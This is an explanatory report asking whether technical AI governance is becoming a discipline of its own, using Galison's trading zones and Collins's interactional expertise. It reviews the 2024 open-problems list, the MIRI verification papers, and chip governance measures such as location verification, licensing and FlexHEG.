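# Technical AI governance: a new discipline or an exchange between machine learning and policy?

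## What a creole field is and how to recognise one

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". It uses "technical" to refer to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and "AI governance" to refer to the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI.

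Watermarking is an example. A watermark is a signal that a developer hides in AI-generated content, which an algorithm can detect but people cannot perceive. In 2023 and 2024 the White House, the G7, the British government and the Council of the European Union took an interest in watermarks. But Reuel and colleagues considered it unsettled whether current watermarks do what policymakers want, and whether they will still do it once AI systems have improved. To settle these questions, someone has to try to remove a watermark, and that person or a colleague has to know what a rule would need the watermark to prove.

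Technical work can help governance in other ways. Someone who tracks progress in AI video generation can warn of deepfakes before they become common. Better ways of testing a model without access to its internals would let independent auditors check whether a company has met a safety requirement. Reuel and colleagues separate their subject from AI safety by excluding work that directly makes an AI system safer, unless it also supports governance.

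Much of the field's work concerns compute, the hardware and processing that developers use to train or run AI models. The usual measure of a training run's compute is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do.

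Reuel and colleagues wrote for people who already worked in other fields. Their guide for readers sorts the open problems by seven backgrounds, including machine-learning theory, cryptography and hardware engineering. A cryptographer can look up the relevant problems, solve one, and go back to cryptography. The guide has no entry for readers whose background is technical AI governance. That gap could be permanent, or there may have been hardly any such readers in 2024, since the workshops that carry the field's name, at the machine-learning conference ICML, came later, in 2025 and 2026.

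Technical AI governance might become a discipline, with students who start in it and colleagues who can judge their work. It might instead remain an exchange, in which people and problems move between the parent fields without forming a lasting field of their own. The parent fields are chiefly machine learning and policy, along with hardware security, cryptography, arms control and measurement theory. An exchange could still do excellent work, but it would depend on translation between these fields, and students would have to train in another field before entering it.

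### Trading zones and their languages

The vocabulary for this question comes from the history of physics. In *Trading Zone* (1999), the historian of science Peter Galison describes twentieth-century physics as three groups, theorists, experimenters and instrument makers, each with its own journals, conferences and, increasingly, doctorates. The groups often disagreed about what entities existed and how to demonstrate them. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists divided in this way cannot fully translate one another's statements. The three groups routinely built detectors and tested theories together, although by Kuhn's criteria they should have found this very hard.

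Galison found a solution in the anthropology of trade. In *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), he imagines two people who swap a salt shaker for a statuette, which is a religious object to one of them and an ornament to the other. They can trade because they only have to agree that the two objects may be exchanged. A trading zone is a setting where groups with different aims and concepts coordinate locally in this way, without agreeing on what the exchanged things mean.

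His smallest example is a single number. Since the late nineteenth century algebraic geometers had been counting how many curves of a given degree fit on certain geometrical spaces. In one such problem they had found 2,875 curves of degree one and, in 1986, 609,250 of degree two. Two Norwegian mathematicians then attacked degree three with a computer. Meanwhile some string theorists, physicists who model particles as tiny strings, said that they could get such numbers by calculating how strings scatter off one another, and offered degrees four, five and even ten within hours. Neither group could follow the other's methods. In 1990 they had one result to compare:

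| Group | Curves of degree three |
|---|---|
| Physicists | 317,206,375 |
| Mathematicians | 2,682,549,425 |

Soon afterwards the Norwegians found an error in their program, and they then got the physicists' figure too. At that point the two groups shared only the disputed number, but it was enough to start from because both cared about it and could tell that somebody had made a mistake. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed, and within a few years the two sides were debating whether to train students who could move between mathematics and physics.

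Galison grades the languages of trading zones by how much people can do in them. A jargon is a few shared terms, a pidgin is a simplified language for a particular task, and a creole is full enough that someone can learn it without first learning either parent language. Human creoles are rich enough for poetry. Galison counts diagrams, computer code and routine ways of handling apparatus as language, along with words. His scientific example of a creole is biochemistry, which grew out of exchanges between biologists and chemists and is now developed enough, he writes, to "grow up in", so a student can begin as a biochemist.

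This transition is not guaranteed. After 1945 nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped that "neutronics" would flourish as a field between them, but it more or less vanished. An eighteenth-century attempt to join Newtonian mechanics to physiology also left no trace. Some of the Korean-English pidgins of the early 1950s disappeared when the Korean War stopped, because people no longer had a reason to speak them. Neutronics is the sobering example for any young hybrid field, because it had three established professions behind it and, presumably, people who were sure it was needed.

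Trade can also be very useful without producing a new field. During the Second World War, the American theorist Julian Schwinger worked on radar alongside radio engineers. The engineers replaced a complicated component with a simple equivalent circuit that gave the same output for the same input, and ignored everything else about it. Schwinger took this approach back to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. It became the basis of his approach to renormalisation, the technique that gives the theory finite and precise predictions. The exchange advanced an existing part of physics. If technical AI governance turned out to be an exchange of this sort, it could still be useful.

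### Cooperation without merger

A creole is one of several ways in which such cooperation can end. *Trading zones revisited* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2017) sorts trading zones by how voluntary or coerced the cooperation is and by how far the groups merge into a single culture. In biochemistry, people cooperated willingly and their cultures merged. In a "fractionated" zone, people cooperate willingly but the groups stay separate, and each shares only a fraction of its way of working with the other, perhaps an object that both use or only a manner of speaking. In an "enforced" zone, the groups also stay separate, but the cooperation is coerced and one side simply delivers what the other specifies. A lasting exchange between machine learning and policy, with no merger, would be a fractionated zone. It would become more like an enforced one the more a funder or a regulator dictated the terms.

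In a fractionated zone, groups rely largely on particular people to communicate, where groups in a creole would use a common language. Some of these people are ambassadors, who spend time with the other group, learn how its members think, and can then speak for them in their home group. Others have trained and worked in one field and then move to another, bringing what Collins and colleagues call "referred expertise" with them. Gravitational-wave physicists used both kinds. They needed astronomers to point telescopes at the source of a possible signal, and colleagues who knew the astronomers could say how they would react to a proposed protocol. Once physicists had detected gravitational waves, the two communities began to merge, and Collins and colleagues expected them to soon form one enterprise with no real trade between them. A fractionated zone can therefore be either a stage on the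 way to merger or an end state, and observing a young field at one moment will not always show which.

People can also avoid the problem of understanding by buying a finished product from specialists who need not know what it is for. Two of the three authors tried this when their research group at Cardiff hired a software firm to write a program for its experiments. The group assumed that the firm would adjust the program as it came to understand the research, but the firm did only what the group could specify in advance and charged extra for changes. The group then hired a programmer, who joined the research team. They advise absorbing expertise rather than buying it when nobody can say at the outset exactly what the work will require. A government office that commissions tests of an AI model faces the same choice.

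Ambassadors need interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with specialists in a field without being able to do their work. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the term to the late 1990s. Harry Collins, a sociologist, had by then spent some years doing fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists and was discussing physics with them much as they did with each other. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the detector project LIGO, over whether noise measurements on a 40-metre prototype were a good enough basis for building instruments four kilometres long.

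*Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2013) describes how Collins later tested this ability. A gravitational-wave physicist put short questions online to Collins and a real physicist, and had to work out which was which. Although Collins could not run the experiments or do the mathematics, he was identified as the physicist slightly more often than the real physicist was.

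Collins and Evans conclude from cases like this one that a person can in principle come to understand a practice completely through its language, and that no test of language alone could then distinguish them from a practitioner. They admit that this is hard to prove or disprove. They also call interactional expertise parasitical. They suggest that the talk of someone who never does the work will wither or become distorted without regular contact with people who do it.

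Easy conversation between machine-learning researchers and policy staff is therefore poor evidence that a hybrid field is a creole, because a healthy exchange would produce the same fluency. A community also cannot sustain itself on conversation alone; some of its members have to do the work they discuss. In a creole that work is part of the field itself, whereas in an exchange it belongs to the parent fields, and the people in the middle depend on it.

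Learning a practical skill from another field does not settle whether a creole has formed either. Gorman and colleagues describe the political scientist Shannon Conley, who joined a genetics laboratory in Vancouver for a three-month project and learned to copy DNA sequences with the polymerase chain reaction. Her work was so good that her mentor photographed the result as a model for others, and she later taught the method to a doctoral student in another laboratory. She had gained more than interactional expertise but was still far from being a geneticist. A lawyer who learns to run a model evaluation, or an engineer who learns to draft a reporting rule, has done something similar.

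### Who controls the posts

The sociologist Jerry Jacobs (2013), in *In Defense of Disciplines*, finds the real difference between disciplines and other fields in who gets hired, which language and skill leave out. He observes that at American universities a discipline joins undergraduate majors, graduate degrees, departments and an academic job market into one system. Departments mostly hire people with degrees in their own discipline, as sociology departments do, even though ideas and techniques pass easily between disciplines. Interdisciplinary centres and programmes far outnumber departments at the major research universities, but they typically don't control faculty hiring and so lack some intellectual independence.

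Jacobs adds that the most successful interdisciplinary lines of work soon acquire national meetings, peer-reviewed journals and specialties, and come to resemble disciplines. Science and technology studies is an example. According to Gorman and colleagues, a few sociologists, anthropologists, historians and psychologists who shared an interest in science found that they needed one another's expertise, slowly began to develop a creole, and founded a society, journals and a discipline. The field is in some ways a closer precedent for technical AI governance than biochemistry, because its founders came together around a subject they all wanted to study.

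Jacobs's evidence comes from universities, but much AI governance work is done elsewhere. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* had authors at policy institutes and AI companies as well as at Stanford and Oxford. Outside universities there are no faculty appointments to control, so the equivalent question is who writes the job description, and whether it asks for training in the field or for a computer science degree plus an interest in policy.

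### Five tests

No published study appears to have asked whether technical AI governance is a creole or a fractionated trading zone. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) use the closest vocabulary in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, drawing on both trading zones and interactional expertise, but they study the language used in rules for AI agents. They argue that people who write these rules borrow words such as "memory", "values" and "trust" from psychology, along with assumptions that hold only for human beings. In their understanding of a trading zone, each group has its own local meaning for a shared word. They warn that two groups can use a word in incompatible senses while each believes the other means the same by it. Their argument is conceptual, and they acknowledge that they cannot show that other words would have led engineers to other decisions. It is still a good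 reason not to count shared vocabulary as evidence of a shared field.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, examines how people in AI safety develop and spread ideas through online communities, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), it finds that close-knit networks and a shared jargon give the community influence but also create a risk that everyone comes to think alike. Neither influence nor close networks show that a field is independent of its parent fields, and the study covers AI safety, a neighbouring community, rather than technical AI governance. *Complex Systems Science* (2012) is a better precedent for method. It maps which disciplines share references in the literature of another would-be field from 2000 to 2008, then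 uses Galison's terms to examine the links between pairs of disciplines, treating a stable creole as the rare outcome.

Collins and Evans complain that writers often invoke trading zones to calm worries about communication without examining how the communication works. Tests that a field could fail offer some protection against this. The five below were assembled for this report from observations by Galison, Collins and his co-authors, and Jacobs, none of whom proposed them as a set. Training matters most because it comes closest to what Galison means by a creole, while the others are mostly conditions under which training could become established. Parts of the field can also get different results, since work on chips might merge with policy while model testing remains an exchange.

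One sign of a creole is that a shared list of open problems steers research. Researchers would take up a problem because others in the field needed the answer, and each solution would change what the others did next. In a rotating exchange, cryptographers would pick the items that resemble cryptography, publish the results as cryptography, and leave the list much as they found it. The list would then be a boundary object, a thing that several groups use for their own purposes, which Galison distinguishes from a trading language. The standard example, from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer, is a collection of Californian plants and animals that amateurs gathered and professionals in different fields used in different ways. The collection never became a field in its own right. Counting citations to the list will not show whether technical AI governance is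 a creole or an exchange, but the reasons given in later papers for choosing a problem might.

**A creole field judges its methods by its own standard.** Scientific groups differ in what they admire and disapprove of, as well as in what they know. Galison recalls that many particle theorists of the 1980s distrusted the mathematics of string theory as too fancy to have any bearing on reality, and thought nuclear physics too casual in accepting partial models. Members of a creole field might, for instance, reject a protocol that every cryptographer accepts as sound because no inspector could run it in an uncooperative owner's data centre, and they would agree among themselves on how to judge such protocols. In a rotating exchange, the standard comes from the parent field. The chip work is good if hardware-security specialists consider it good, and papers mention its use to a regulator only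 in the introduction.

**A creole field has its own reviewers.** Separate journals and meetings are the classic marks of a distinct scientific community, and Galison uses them to tell his three groups of physicists apart. But Jacobs counted hundreds of new journals that connect disciplines while covering only a very narrow topic, so the existence of a venue is now weak evidence. Who reviews the submissions matters more. In a creole field, the reviewers would publish mainly in that field and could reject a paper by its own standards. A rotating exchange would borrow reviewers from machine learning and policy. The machine-learning reviewer would check the experiment, the policy reviewer would check the relevance, and quite possibly nobody would check whether the experiment supports the policy.

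One sign of a creole field is that it has native practitioners, people whose first research training and professional identity lie in the hybrid field itself. The founders of any field must have trained elsewhere, as those of science and technology studies did, so the evidence has to come from the second generation. In a creole, students would have supervisors who work in the field, learn its methods as their first methods, and identify with it professionally. A rotating exchange would keep recruiting computer scientists who learn some policy and lawyers who learn some machine learning. Many would become very good at it, and some would later return to their original fields. Short courses and fellowships are consistent with either, since they can start a career in the field or only prepare people to act as go-betweens.

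**A creole field has jobs and money that outlast any one patron.** The wartime pidgins in Korea died out when the circumstances that produced them ended, and a field can lose its reason to exist when a foundation changes its priorities or a government closes an office. Jacobs's point about hiring also applies, because whoever controls the posts decides what training is worth having. In a creole, several kinds of employer would offer lasting posts that require the field's own training, people from the field would choose whom to appoint, and losing any one funder would eliminate only some of the posts. In a rotating exchange, posts would depend on a patron's current interest, and when that changed, people would return to the machine-learning laboratories, law faculties and ministries that had remained their professional homes.

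## The shared list of open problems

Early research on AI governance was mostly about social and political questions. Reuel and colleagues describe Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) as mainly about subjects such as labour displacement, inequality, shifts in national power and AI race dynamics. Some of these subjects quickly raise engineering problems. For example, if a race leads developers to neglect safety, governments may want security mechanisms that someone has to design.

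In 2020 Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, on how developers can make claims that outsiders can check. It discusses ten mechanisms, some institutional (such as outside audits), some in software (such as audit trails) and some in hardware (such as precise measurement of compute). In 2022 a forum post titled "AI Governance Needs Technical Work" made the general argument.

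Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall, Lisa Soder and Trond Arne Undheim started from the government side. They surveyed policy documents from the EU, the US and China and found significant gaps between what governments hoped to do and the tools and expertise needed to do it, according to *Position Paper at ICML*, an announcement by interface, a European think tank whose AI governance team includes Soder.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* came out in July 2024 and appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2025. Bucknall and Reuel led the project. Shortly before the paper's release, Bucknall told an audience that the subject could be defined in several ways and that Reuel and colleagues had settled on one, which suggests they had some freedom to decide what the field was.

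### Capacities and targets

The paper arranges its 101 example research questions on a grid. One side lists four capacities that people need to govern AI. Assessment means evaluating AI systems and their effects on society. Access means being able to interact with a system, including its internals, and to obtain relevant data with an acceptable loss of privacy. Verification means checking claims about a system, and security means protecting its components from unauthorised access, use or tampering.

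The other side has four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment (the use of AI systems in the real world). Each capacity applies to each target, which makes sixteen cells. The examples below paraphrase problems that Reuel and colleagues discuss.

| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Finding harmful or unlicensed training data | Working out which chips and workloads matter | Making tests of models reliable | Measuring effects on society |
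| **Access** | Letting outsiders study datasets without breaching privacy | Giving academic researchers enough compute | Letting outside auditors examine models | Sharing records of how people use AI |
| **Verification** | Proving what data a developer used | Confirming where chips are and what they run | Proving that a model has a claimed property | Checking audits and identifying AI-generated content |
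| **Security** | Preventing extraction of training data | Making chips resist tampering | Preventing theft of models | Making models hard to modify for harmful use |

Two further capacities apply to all four targets. Operationalization means translating ethical principles, laws and policy goals into technical procedures or standards. Ecosystem monitoring means tracking the development of AI and its effects so that decision-makers can anticipate problems.

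Reuel and colleagues adapted the targets from categories that Rishi Bommasani and colleagues introduced in 2023. The six capacities depend more on judgement. Reuel and colleagues call them "neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive" but believe they cover the most important clusters of work. Overlaps are easy to find. A regulator who searches a training dataset for stolen text is assessing data, but if the developer has already denied using any, the same search also verifies a claim.

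The grid omits organisational processes, such as how a company decides to release a model. Reuel and colleagues recognise that regulators could target these processes directly, but leave them out because the difficulties are mostly non-technical. Where a process does raise a technical problem, they put it under the most closely related target. For example, a company cannot honour an author's request to opt out of training unless it can find that author's work in its data. They also exclude governments' own use of AI and the use of AI to defend against harms from other AI.

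In a footnote, Reuel and colleagues compare technical AI governance to regulatory technology, which banks use to comply with rules, and supervisory technology, which their supervisors use to oversee them. The comparison suits problems that arise under existing law, such as checking the licences of training data. It suits other parts of the list less well, because Reuel and colleagues call many of the tools "hypothetical and speculative", and some would serve agreements that no government has signed. Regulatory technology is mainly a business, in which programmers and compliance staff make products for banks. If the parallel holds, technical AI governance could be useful for decades as an exchange between machine learning and policy, without becoming a discipline.

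### From a legal question to a technical one

The assessment of data illustrates how the grid divides a policy question into narrower ones. Suppose a regulator wants to penalise developers who train models on material they had no right to use. The regulator needs to know whether such material was in the training data and who put it there. Knowing how the material affected the model would also help the regulator decide how serious the matter is.

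Reuel and colleagues treat the first of these as a detection problem across trillions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes). A program can easily find American social security numbers by their format and direct copies by matching them against the original. Copyright infringement is much harder to detect, because someone has to know the law, judge how similar the wording must be to infringe, and consider what the developer intends to do with the text.

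An engineer can still build a tool by picking a threshold, say an 80% match, and flagging everything above it. But the tool measures only wording and leaves out rights and use, which a court would also consider. Whoever picked the threshold has therefore made a legal decision, perhaps without noticing.

Regulators and auditors often have no access to a model's training data, so they have to infer its contents from the model's behaviour. They can estimate how likely it is that a particular text was included, or look for hidden marks that writers placed in their work beforehand. Reuel and colleagues say that these methods are not robust. An estimate that a novel was probably in the data may be enough for a researcher, but a regulator who wants to fine a company needs evidence that will withstand a legal challenge.

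Developers may not know where their data came from either. People who combine datasets often misreport the licences. The Data Provenance Initiative, a large audit of open collections used for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), traced sources, licences and creators, but extending it to other data would take a lot of work. Large datasets are also harder to inspect. The ROOTS search tool lets researchers inspect the 1.6 terabytes of text used to train BLOOM, an open language model, but FineWeb, an English dataset, has 45 terabytes.

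A dataset can be biased because of its overall mix even if every item is unobjectionable, so a rule that requires removing bad items would not fix the problem. It is also hard to show that particular data caused a model to behave badly. One method, TRAK, requires researchers to train several versions of a model on different parts of the data. Researchers had tried it only on small models, and Reuel and colleagues thought it was unlikely to work on the largest ones.

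Removing illegal images from a dataset can make them easier to find. LAION-5B, a large image dataset, consists of descriptions and links to images hosted elsewhere on the web. If its maintainers delete the links to illegal images, anyone who compares the old version with the new one gets a list of where to find them. The maintainers could hide the deletion, but methods for doing so could also undermine the public change logs that show outsiders how developers handle data. A legislator who didn't know how such a dataset works would be unlikely to think of this conflict or write a rule for it.

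So engineers don't learn what infringement means in law, and legislators may never hear about the conflict over deletion. In their guide for readers, Reuel and colleagues suggest the problem of identifying problematic data to cryptographers and software engineers, but the guide has no entry for lawyers. The omission is understandable in a paper for technical researchers and their funders, but it leaves open who would choose the threshold.

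### The readers and the authors

Of the guide's 35 problem areas, 25 appear under at least two backgrounds, which slightly weakens the impression that the guide was only meant to recruit from outside. The verification of computing workloads appears under five: machine-learning theory, cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware engineering and software engineering. Anyone who worked on it for long would probably have to learn from several of the other backgrounds, and hybrid fields can start that way. But specialists could also each solve one part and return to their own fields.

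Operationalization means turning law and policy into engineering, so it is the most obviously hybrid part of the scheme. But the guide lists only readers from machine learning and cybersecurity for it.

The author list seems to point the other way. Reuel and colleagues are 33 people with 25 listed affiliations. Oxford, Stanford and MIT each appear twice and one entry is "Independent Researcher", which leaves about 21 separate organisations. A wide range of people therefore put their names to one definition and one set of categories.

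The number of authors suggests more agreement than there is. According to a note on the first page, authorship implies endorsement of the whole paper only for Reuel and Bucknall. Seventeen of the 33 were affiliated with Stanford, Oxford or the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. The author list shows that people from many institutions thought the project worth contributing to, but not that they would judge a solution by the same standard, which matters more for a creole.

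### Does the list steer research?

Reuel and colleagues also put the open questions in an online repository, so researchers can consult them without reading the whole paper. A small sample from the field's workshops, one talk from 2025 and six papers from 2026, gives some idea of whether researchers choose problems from the list. The comparison is by subject, not by citation. All six papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has proposed an international agreement to restrict AI training, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes them.

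Four of the six fit the list closely. Robi Rahman takes up question 14, how efficiently developers can train models on many small clusters of chips, and question 15, how to identify attempts to do so. In Rahman's simulations, a developer with less than $4 billion of hardware, split into units too small for regulators to monitor, could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest threshold in current regulation. Questions 16 and 17 concern signatures in a processor's activity that might reveal training. Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a classifier that detects training from measurements such as memory use and power consumption. Naci Cankaya's two papers, one written with colleagues, concern the verification of compute.

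In the 2025 talk *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues propose a way to test the safety of a finished application instead of the model underneath it. Their proposal also fits the list, under the assessment of deployment.

Five out of seven is a high proportion, but it is weak evidence of influence because the list has 101 questions, and most work in the area would relate to at least one of them. The organisers may also have favoured work that resembled the list. According to the programme of ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025), four of the eight organisers had co-written it. But only four of the 27 groups that presented work included an author of the list, so the workshop did attract other people.

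The reasons researchers give for their choices are more informative. Goh and colleagues point out that most safety testing concerns foundation models, the general models that developers build applications on, although the instructions, document searches and filters around a model also affect safety. They tried their framework on several applications in their own organisation, so the problem they chose seems to have come from their work. MIRI justifies its verification research by the needs of an international agreement, and none of its six summaries mentions the list.

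A question on the list can remain useful after the policy that motivated it ends. Reuel and colleagues justified research on classifying workloads partly by citing Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the journal version of the list appeared. Rahman and Tajdari still worked on the problem, with a different policy in mind. The question was evidently a good one, but the list was probably not why researchers kept working on it.

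The projects in MIRI's own agenda are more closely connected. The team starts from a single political aim, an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI until people can build it safely, and works out what a halt would require. Rahman's simulations show where limits on compute would have gaps. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a lasting halt would also have to cover algorithms and data, because progress in one could make up for restrictions on another. Scher examines nearly thirty ways to check whether researchers are complying, including international search warrants and reviews of training code. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends steps that governments could take now, such as keeping track of chips, to preserve the option of restraint.

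Neither Scher's paper nor Barnett's clearly fits any of the list's questions. Reuel and colleagues take no position on which governance proposals are desirable, and they expect some of the aims behind their questions to conflict. For example, wide access to a model can make it less secure. Such a list can help people who disagree about policy, but it gives them little reason to build on one another's results. MIRI's six papers do build towards a common end, but they come from one team, so they are a research programme and not yet a field.

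The list has had a clearer effect on how people describe the subject. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei call the research a field and define it in almost exactly the words of the 2024 paper. A shared definition is at least a piece of jargon in Galison's terms, and it lets researchers with different aims submit to the same workshop.

Other lists and complaints have followed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) appeared in July, and its references include new government documents on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Only two of the first 25 questions on the 2024 list are about agents. In March 2026 more than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists met in Washington, and *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) reports a recurring worry that evaluations, standards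 and safety frameworks were falling behind what policymakers asked of them. The 2024 list had not closed the gap that prompted it, though this may simply be because demand grew faster than supply.

### Technical fixes and political choices

Critics use "techno-solutionism" to mean relying on technical fixes for complex problems that are often about values. They worry that such fixes escape democratic oversight and create new problems that need further fixes. Reuel and colleagues raise this objection to their own project, citing Michael and colleagues (2020), Lindgren and Dignum (2023), Angel and Boyd (2024) and Allen (2024).

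The copyright threshold shows how a technical fix could unintentionally replace a political choice. Once a working detector exists, a legislature can write it into a rule. The argument about what authors deserve then becomes an argument about the detector's settings, conducted mostly by engineers. Reuel and colleagues give a more serious example from hardware. A mechanism that shows a government who is training the largest models could also help it spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes.

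They reply that they do not claim the tools are feasible, and that solving every problem on the list would not solve AI governance. Some problems may need mainly non-technical solutions, such as giving the countries that AI affects a proper role in international decisions. They still expect technical progress to make governance more robust "on net". Reuel and colleagues repeat the warning against techno-solutionism in the paper's short policy brief.

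This answers the charge as the paper defines it, which concerns people who rely solely on technical fixes. It is a weaker answer to the milder worry that the choice of what to build will favour some policies over others. A government in a hurry is likely to adopt whatever is ready. If researchers spend five years on chip monitoring, there will be a working prototype, whether or not its designers took a position on whether it should be used. The paper offers no way to weigh that effect against the benefits, so its "on net" claim remains a judgement.

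A list of technical problems can miss useful verification measures. In Scher's survey of verification methods, MIRI picks out legal protections for whistleblowers as an easy first step because they need no technical research and development. For the same reason, they fall outside the definition of technical AI governance. A reader who knew only the list could conclude that verification was a problem just for cryptographers and chip designers.

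There is also disagreement about whether the technical work can be separated from the social. Reuel and colleagues value technical work as an instrument for governing, and contrast their approach with sociotechnical research, which treats society and technology as one system. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) describes a similar division of labour, in which policymakers set goals, technical experts determine what is feasible, and the two groups keep talking to each other. This is a well-run exchange, and it works best when policymakers know at the start what to ask for. However, the maintainers of LAION-5B could not have told them about the problem with deleted links until someone had tried to delete some.

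## Governing AI through chips

Chips are easier to govern than algorithms or datasets because they are physical and expensive, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Anyone who has an algorithm or a dataset can copy it at almost no cost, and no government can count the copies. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, a large open model, on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU) made for AI. At $25,000 each, the price given in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the chips alone would have cost about $410 million. Rahman adds that governments can find data centres of that size using satellite images and power-grid records.

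A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or around a chip that reports or limits where the chip runs or what it does. Political interest in these mechanisms comes mostly from export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it indisputable that chips still reach unauthorised countries. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

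Researchers also see chips as a way to check compliance with a future treaty that limits AI training. An export officer may only need to know where a chip is, but a treaty inspector also has to know what it is computing.

### Where a chip is

The leading proposal for locating a chip relies on the time a message takes to reach it and come back. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The server checks the signature and times the exchange. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

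The signal had to travel to the chip and back, so the distance cannot exceed the signal's speed multiplied by half the round-trip time:

*distance ≤ speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away, so it lies within a circle of that radius around the server. With several servers in different places, the chip must lie where their circles overlap.

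Real networks are slower than this calculation assumes, because cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make the circle larger, and a slow reply could mean either a distant chip or a bad connection. An owner can also add delay on purpose but cannot remove the travel time, so a fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there could not answer a Singapore server over fibre in less than 26 milliseconds.

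A smuggler couldn't hide a chip in Shenzhen by having an ordinary computer in Singapore reply for it and forward each request, because the request would still have to reach the chip and return. A radio link would help a little. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a cautious regulator would take a 10-millisecond reply to mean only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

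Stealing the key defeats the check. The computer in Singapore could then sign the replies itself while the chip ran in Shenzhen, and the server would measure the distance to that computer instead of the chip. The method's security therefore depends mostly on how well the chip protects its key.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that locating a chip by how quickly it replies to a server is harder to fake than GPS and, although much less precise, precise enough for export control. It judges a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. To place a chip within 20 miles over fibre, the server must receive a reply within about a third of a millisecond, so it has to be close to the chip.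 That accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which warehouse it is in.

CSET compared timing with other geolocation methods, inventory tools, and inspections by mail, by video and in person. It judged them on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and preferred a central timing system with physical inspections to follow up its leads. CSET expects the cost to be feasible but "non-trivial", and says the shortcomings have had too little attention. It sees the main benefits as leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. This claim is modest and believable, since a chip that stops responding gives an investigator a reason to visit.

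### Usage limits and tamper protection

A location check only reports where a chip is, but a licence can also stop the chip from working. In offline licensing, an idea that Rahman takes from Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, each chip needs a time-limited licence from an authority. The chip checks the authority's signature on the licence and stops working when the licence expires, unless it has been renewed. A smuggled chip would therefore become useless once its licence expired. The chip would need a clock or usage counter that its owner cannot turn back, because otherwise the owner could keep the licence from expiring.

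A companion mechanism, the "fixed set", would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a group of chips approved in advance. The owner could still use each group but could not join many groups into one large training cluster. Rahman notes that neither mechanism exists on current hardware and owners cannot add them to chips without suitable firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip). Chips already in use would remain outside such rules for as long as they work.

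The owner of a chip physically holds it, perhaps for years, and can open it, probe it or alter its power supply to extract the key. Designers of secure hardware respond with enclosures that detect intrusion and erase the keys, after which the device can no longer prove it is genuine.

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple combined these ideas in 2025 in the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor sits beside the AI chip in a secure enclosure and monitors how the owner uses the chip. It can check a rule, such as a limit on the compute in a training run, and report only whether the owner has kept to it. The design is flexible because new software can change the rules, so governments wouldn't have to decide in advance what a treaty will say. But whoever can approve that software controls every chip that runs it, and rival governments would have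 to agree on who that should be.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a complete FlexHEG. The working prototypes are for the simpler task of locating chips. The CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for mandatory location checks, says some of these prototypes already run on H100s.

Petrie also co-wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* with Aidan O'Gara, Kulp and seven others. The paper grew out of a multidisciplinary workshop, and the programme of ICML's 2025 governance workshop lists all ten authors among its speakers. O'Gara and colleagues propose that chips could report how much compute a training run used, how the cluster was arranged and where it was, and could also enforce rules. They present secure and scalable ways of doing this mainly as open research questions. The academic co-authors include several specialists in hardware security,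 who are best placed to judge whether an enclosure would withstand tampering by a determined owner.

### What a chip is computing

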